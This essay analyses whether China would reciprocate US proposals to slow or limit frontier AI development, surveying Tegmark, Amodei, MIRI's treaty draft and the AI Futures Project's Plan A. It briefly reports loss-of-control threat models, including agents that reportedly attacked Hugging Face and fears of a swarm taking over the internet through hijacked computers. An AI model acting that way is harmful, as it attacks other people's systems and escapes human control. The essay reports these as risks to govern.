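Speaking in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, Geoffrey Hinton came close to predicting reciprocity. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (2025), he said that countries would collaborate on research into keeping AI under human control, though he did not expect them to work together at all times against dangerous uses of AI. He reasoned that the methods for training a benevolent AI may be "moderately independent" of the methods for making it smarter, so a country could share what it learned about safety without giving away its lead.

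That is a forecast of joint research, which is much easier than joint restraint because China could share all its safety techniques and still train the largest model it could afford.

Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose statements call for red lines that states would enforce together. Their involvement shows that they thought Chinese cooperation was worth pursuing. It is weaker evidence that they expected Beijing to agree, since people also sign such statements to change a government's mind.

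Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, based his hope instead on each country's self-interest. In *The Hopium Wars*, an essay from October 2024, he argued that an American race to build human-level AI "virtually guarantees" a Chinese one. He called this a suicide race because developers were closer to building such AI than to controlling it, so both countries would lose if either succeeded. He proposed that each government set its own safety standards for AI without waiting for a treaty, as governments already do for medicines and aircraft, and keep human-level AI off the market until its makers showed they could control it. The two countries could then align their standards and press other countries to adopt them.

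On this view, Washington only needs China's leaders to recognise a danger to themselves, not to return a favour. The Party has good reason to fear a system beyond its control, and the warnings in *Qiushi* suggest that some of its writers do. But two years after Tegmark's essay, neither country had adopted the kind of standard he described. Both governments may have thought the danger too distant to justify the burden. If so, self-interest might still lead them to adopt one later, though perhaps not in time.

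Tegmark met two Chinese scientists by video at an event that Senator Bernie Sanders held on Capitol Hill at the end of April 2026. Both scientists have advised the Chinese government. In the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Zeng Yi said that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough, and that the world now needed "concrete, implementable" action instead of more consensus. Xue Lan said it was inaccurate to describe the United States and China as being in an AI race. He wanted them to find "safe zones" for cooperation, such as shared safety standards and technical protocols.

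Sanders asked Xue what China was doing about the risks. Xue described principles, data laws, rules for chatbots and voluntary company pledges, and said regulators avoided heavy punishment unless there was a clear danger to the public. He did not mention a limit on how capable a model could be, or suggest that Beijing would accept one. An American listener could reasonably have concluded that influential Chinese scientists wanted a deal, but not that their government did.

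A few days earlier, a group from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, had returned from a six-day trip to Shanghai and Beijing to discuss loss of control. The institute's *Ahead of Beijing* reports that the two sides had common ground. This supports the claim that China might reciprocate, because people who agree about a danger have something to negotiate about, although they may disagree about who should give up what.

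Some hopeful writers relied partly on threats. RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century* (2025) proposes that Trump and Xi agree not to build superintelligence. If China refused, the United States could threaten cyberattacks on any data centre that broke the ban. The article suggests that the threat might be unnecessary, because many leading Chinese academics had warned of existential risk and a report from a 2024 Central Committee meeting had listed AI alongside biohazards and natural disasters. But a deal that depended on the threat would be coercion rather than reciprocity. The article also probably overstates Washington's ability to stop China by force, since China could hide or defend its data centres and retaliate against American ones.

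### Dario Amodei and the case for staying ahead

The best-known opposing view was that democracies should get well ahead and then offer China terms. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called this an "entente" in October 2024. In the passage Tegmark quotes, a coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly, deny its adversaries chips and gain military superiority. Its rivals would eventually be better off giving up the competition and accepting a share of the benefits. Tegmark placed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote the influential *Situational Awareness*, in the same camp. He said both men accepted that machines could take over, and differed from him mainly in expecting to keep control.

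Amodei did expect China to hold back eventually, but because it would be losing. A government that expects its rival to yield only from weakness has no reason to offer restraint early.

The rise of the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025 strengthened his view. In his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which ChinaTalk quotes, he wrote that the company's releases made export controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". In his statement on the Paris summit that February, published by Anthropic, he listed the need for democracies to keep the lead as the first subject for the next summit, ahead of the risks of AI. He also expected AI as capable as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" to arrive, possibly by 2026 or 2027.

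His company held the same position for the rest of the year. In September 2025 it stopped selling to companies majority-owned by entities based in China and other restricted regions, wherever in the world those companies were. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic at the Senate that December, called access to advanced chips and chip-making tools the most important controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. Anthropic has also published two scenarios for 2028, based on the premise that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment".

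None of this depended much on how Beijing might respond to an offer. Amodei's evidence was that Chinese developers were good and would be better with more chips, and that China was an autocracy with a high-tech surveillance state. Someone with those worries might reject a deal even if China was sure to keep it, because the deal could leave an authoritarian government close behind. He and Tegmark therefore disagreed less about Chinese intentions than about which was worse, rule by a dictatorship with powerful AI or rule by the AI itself.

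Critics disputed different parts of his argument. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects to his citing the Chinese threat as one reason his company must help the United States. In June 2026, the Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* accepted his account of the danger but argued that one group of countries could not govern risks on that scale. It called for a process at the UN General Assembly and for ways to check compliance that would work between rivals with little trust in each other.

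In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers, but that two developments had since convinced him that companies must slow down. First, AI was now helping to build its successors, and progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. Second, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He thought that an extra year or two, if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk.

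His plan has three steps. First, companies let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-like access, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible".

Amodei raised China last, and with a doubt. Neither of the two reasons he gave for changing his mind concerned China. He had become more afraid of AI but no more hopeful about Beijing, and he still wanted pacing to preserve the American lead and the chip controls to stay.

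### Asking for the means to "pace the frontier"

Amodei took his phrase from *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that employees of the leading American AI companies had published that July. It eventually gathered 1,386 signatures, including those of the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. The signatories warned that AI research done by AI might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing that research.

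The text does not name China, though it mentions countries as well as companies when describing the pressure not to slow down alone. It therefore makes only the third claim, that Washington should ask. Some signatories went further in personal comments. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, wrote that such a measure would work "only if it is done internationally" and that a bad version could make things worse. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no one was willing to stop alone and that survival depended on coordinating to slow down, but neither he nor Sutskever predicted what Beijing would do.

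One criticism is that the phrase is hollow. Fortune (2026) called the language careful and "slightly vague". The signatories did not say how fast was too fast, name a capability at which work should stop, or promise to do anything themselves. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so a company that the measures would restrain helped shape the request for them. Amodei later wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

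The criticism is fair if the statement was meant as a commitment, since a company that intended to race could have let its staff sign it. But the request has some substance, because most of the devices and institutions needed to check an agreement do not exist, and neither government could sign a reliable one without them. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave another defence, saying he signed because the statement helped to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. Laboratories that would slow down only if they thought the others would too could act differently after learning that the others' chief scientists shared the worry.

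In *Import AI 467*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark went further than the statement he had signed. He wrote that some levels of intelligence might be too dangerous to pursue for now, and described the whole problem as one of collective action among companies and governments. For that reasoning to extend to China, researchers at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot would have to share his belief, and the statement came only from American laboratories.

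Chinese experts were unimpressed when the chief executives joined the debate over a slowdown. They thought Americans on both sides shared the aim of containing China and keeping US technological supremacy, as Qi (2026) reported in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. Their suspicion had some basis, because both Amodei and his opponents in Washington said they wanted to stay ahead of China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, had argued that same week that America would lose its edge under a moratorium.

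### A treaty whatever Beijing now intends

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has argued most consistently that a treaty is necessary, however unwilling governments are. Its November 2025 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, states that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to stop. It argues that leaders would be willing to stop if they understood the danger, and that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade them.

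The draft would work like this:

- The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, and other countries would join later.
- Training runs above 10²⁴ calculations would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.
- Members could punish violations with sanctions at first and, if those failed, with other means of disrupting the project.
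- The halt would last until researchers had a long record of solving alignment problems, possibly for decades.

MIRI did not claim that Beijing would sign the agreement in 2025, and proposed starting with smaller steps to build confidence. It also admitted that the agreement would give up the American lead. It thought the agreement needed China because, by its estimate, a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, while a pact between the two countries that was not enforced elsewhere might last a couple of years before another country caught up.

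The argument that leaders would act if they understood the danger is hard to test. If a government hears the warnings and carries on, MIRI can reply that the government has not yet understood the danger. A government might also believe the warnings and conclude that it should build superintelligence first, more carefully than its rival would. Amodei believed in the danger for years and drew roughly that conclusion.

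MIRI later collected evidence about China in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from April that it updated in October. MIRI asserts that China has consistently signalled willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. Most of the signals it lists are general statements about human control and cooperation. The most relevant one comes from Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that continued "reckless competition among countries" would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious but ignored danger. His statement bears more directly on mutual restraint than a promise to keep AI under human control, because he was criticising the race itself.

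The memo is a good but one-sided collection. It places Zeng Yi's warnings about extinction beside speeches by Xi and Li Qiang, although Zeng cannot speak for the state. The 2017 document it cites is China's national AI development plan, which was mostly about building AI faster. MIRI updated the memo on 13 October, a month after Beijing had dismissed the American calls for a slowdown, but the memo does not mention the dismissal. It supports the claim that China might agree, but does not prove that China would.

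Others have drafted or promoted treaties on similar grounds. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* calls for Trump and Xi to ban the development of unsafe AI, partly because each country might otherwise sabotage the other's projects for fear of being dominated. Guerreschi, who leads a coalition named after America's 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy, is trying to reach about a dozen people who might persuade Trump to propose a treaty.

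A different objection concerns how China is governed. *Local detours on a narrow path* concludes that *A Narrow Path*, a treaty proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, would probably struggle in China because it makes unrealistic assumptions about how one-party systems work. The proposal could struggle for this reason even if Xi sincerely wanted a treaty. The drafters of any agreement would need to know which Chinese body could order a laboratory to stop, and whether that body would let outsiders confirm that the laboratory had stopped.

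### Plan A and the odds of a deal

The most detailed argument that China might agree to mutual restraint came from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* presents this "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction, though the group thought it plausible enough to aim for.

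Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text, explained in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, why the group thought China would agree. The scenario assumes that the American government is wise but that every other country behaves as it naturally would, which includes cheating when it would benefit. Chinese leaders in the scenario share the American fears about speed and social disruption, and they cannot rule out human extinction. They are also losing the race, so an enforced tie would be better for them. Inspectors would cover an estimated 98.5 per cent of all AI chips, and the group calculated that a secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

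The deal would still allow fast progress. Both countries would raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities, pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts, and use AI systems of that level to work on alignment. Alexander cited the history of arms control as a reason not to wait longer than necessary. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia broke down over Ukraine and expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

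Alexander wrote that he had been "in despair" for a year or two before Plan A, and that it now seemed the best hope of doing something good. His mood changed because he found the plan workable, not because of new evidence from Beijing. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he argued more narrowly that ordinary safety rules affect the race too little to matter. If so, Washington can adopt them without waiting for China, and reciprocity matters only for measures that would slow American developers a lot.

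In an interview recorded on 27 and 28 July, Kokotajlo said the authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent, and that even then he thought there would be about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Together, these figures imply a 4 to 17 per cent chance that the countries strike such a deal and avoid catastrophe under it.

This is a small team's judgement of its own proposal, and it dates from before Beijing dismissed the slowdown and before the September summit. Nobody appears to have published a survey asking AI researchers or professional forecasters how likely the two countries are to agree on limits. The surveys people usually cite measure fear of AI rather than expectations of China. In one from 2023, which MIRI's draft quotes, 38 per cent of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an "extremely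 bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

Even the 5 to 20 per cent is not a forecast of Chinese reciprocity, because a deal also needs an American offer. A 10 per cent chance of a deal, which is within the published range, could reflect a 20 per cent chance that Washington makes a serious offer and a 50 per cent chance that Beijing accepts it, or a 50 per cent chance of an offer and a 20 per cent chance of acceptance. Advocates should concentrate on persuading Americans in the first case, but worry much more about China in the second.

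Kokotajlo had changed his mind about the order and now thought the United States should regulate its own companies before inviting China to match it. Since Chinese developers build largely on American progress, he expected an American slowdown to slow them too. This plan requires less initial trust in Beijing, but it depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American progress.

### Testing the hopeful and the doubtful arguments

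The strongest argument for hoping that China would reciprocate relies on self-interest rather than goodwill. China's leaders would lose power to an AI they could not control, China is behind the United States in AI, and inspections could partly substitute for trust. A government in that position might accept a verified agreement that left neither country ahead.

But being behind makes a tie attractive only to leaders who think that coming second would be disastrous. In a discussion of *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a defender of Plan A conceded that the case for China wanting a deal is significantly weaker if China catches up or does not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. Both conditions were at least partly met by late 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a five-month-old American model on some hacking tests, and Matt Sheehan says China's leaders see AI as a way to improve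 many industries rather than as a race to one decisive machine. The essay *Please don't win the AI race* argues instead that Beijing's spending shows it understands what a superintelligence would be worth. If that is right, China has a stronger motive for both a deal and sabotage.

The case for doubting Chinese reciprocity rests on China's response to suggestions that AI development slow down. China dismissed the proposal in September, and prominent advisers were still rejecting the idea in December. Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount". Gao said that China should not restrict AI "simply because of one concern or another", and that regulators should instead make AI systems trustworthy.

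This is evidence against the claim that China would reciprocate, because a government eager for mutual restraint could have replied with its own terms. It is weaker evidence against the claim that China might reciprocate, since Gao advises the state but does not decide its policy, and the United States has not publicly made a reciprocal offer for China to refuse.

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* raises a problem that would remain even if both governments were honest. Plan A attracts China by giving its companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Alexander would presumably answer that AI will create enough wealth to satisfy everyone. That might persuade a government that cares about how rich it becomes,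 but not one that mainly cares whether its rival is stronger.

Some readers worry instead that China would sign and cheat. The AI Futures Project put a secret project's chance of success at less than 10 per cent and concluded that one would not be worth trying. A reader objected that China would win regardless, because the agreement would slow the United States. But the agreement would also slow China's declared laboratories. The objection still has some force, because sharing research would help the trailing country more than the leader, and a country that cheated would keep that gain until it was caught.

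### China's conduct or Washington's?

The researchers' doubts about whether China would hold back came mainly from its political system, its progress in AI and, after September 2026, its response to the companies' proposal. They also doubted that a deal would happen at all, which had at least as much to do with the United States as with China. MIRI found both governments insufficiently worried, Guerreschi's campaign is trying to persuade people around Trump, and the first step in Kokotajlo's revised plan is American regulation.

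Testing China's intentions was also politically risky in the United States. After the Sanders event, a Washington Post editorial called his hopes for cooperation a dangerous fantasy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. Less than five months later, Bessent proposed an AI incident channel to Beijing.

Some of the pessimism began in Silicon Valley. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology executives promoted the idea of a race that America had to win. The day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". The executives had commercial reasons to say this, since a government that thinks it is in an AI war is unlikely to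 regulate the companies building AI. Their motives are a reason to look for evidence about China from people with less to gain, though they do not make the claim false.

Safety advocates sometimes adopted the same language for tactical reasons. In May 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz criticised looser chip exports in *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion*, arguing that a government set on winning the race should at least try to win it. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that this was a surprisingly common mistake in the AI safety community. Mowshowitz's point was conditional and reasonable on its own terms. But people who repeatedly argue for safety measures as ways to beat China make it harder to argue later for a deal with China, even if they wanted one all along.
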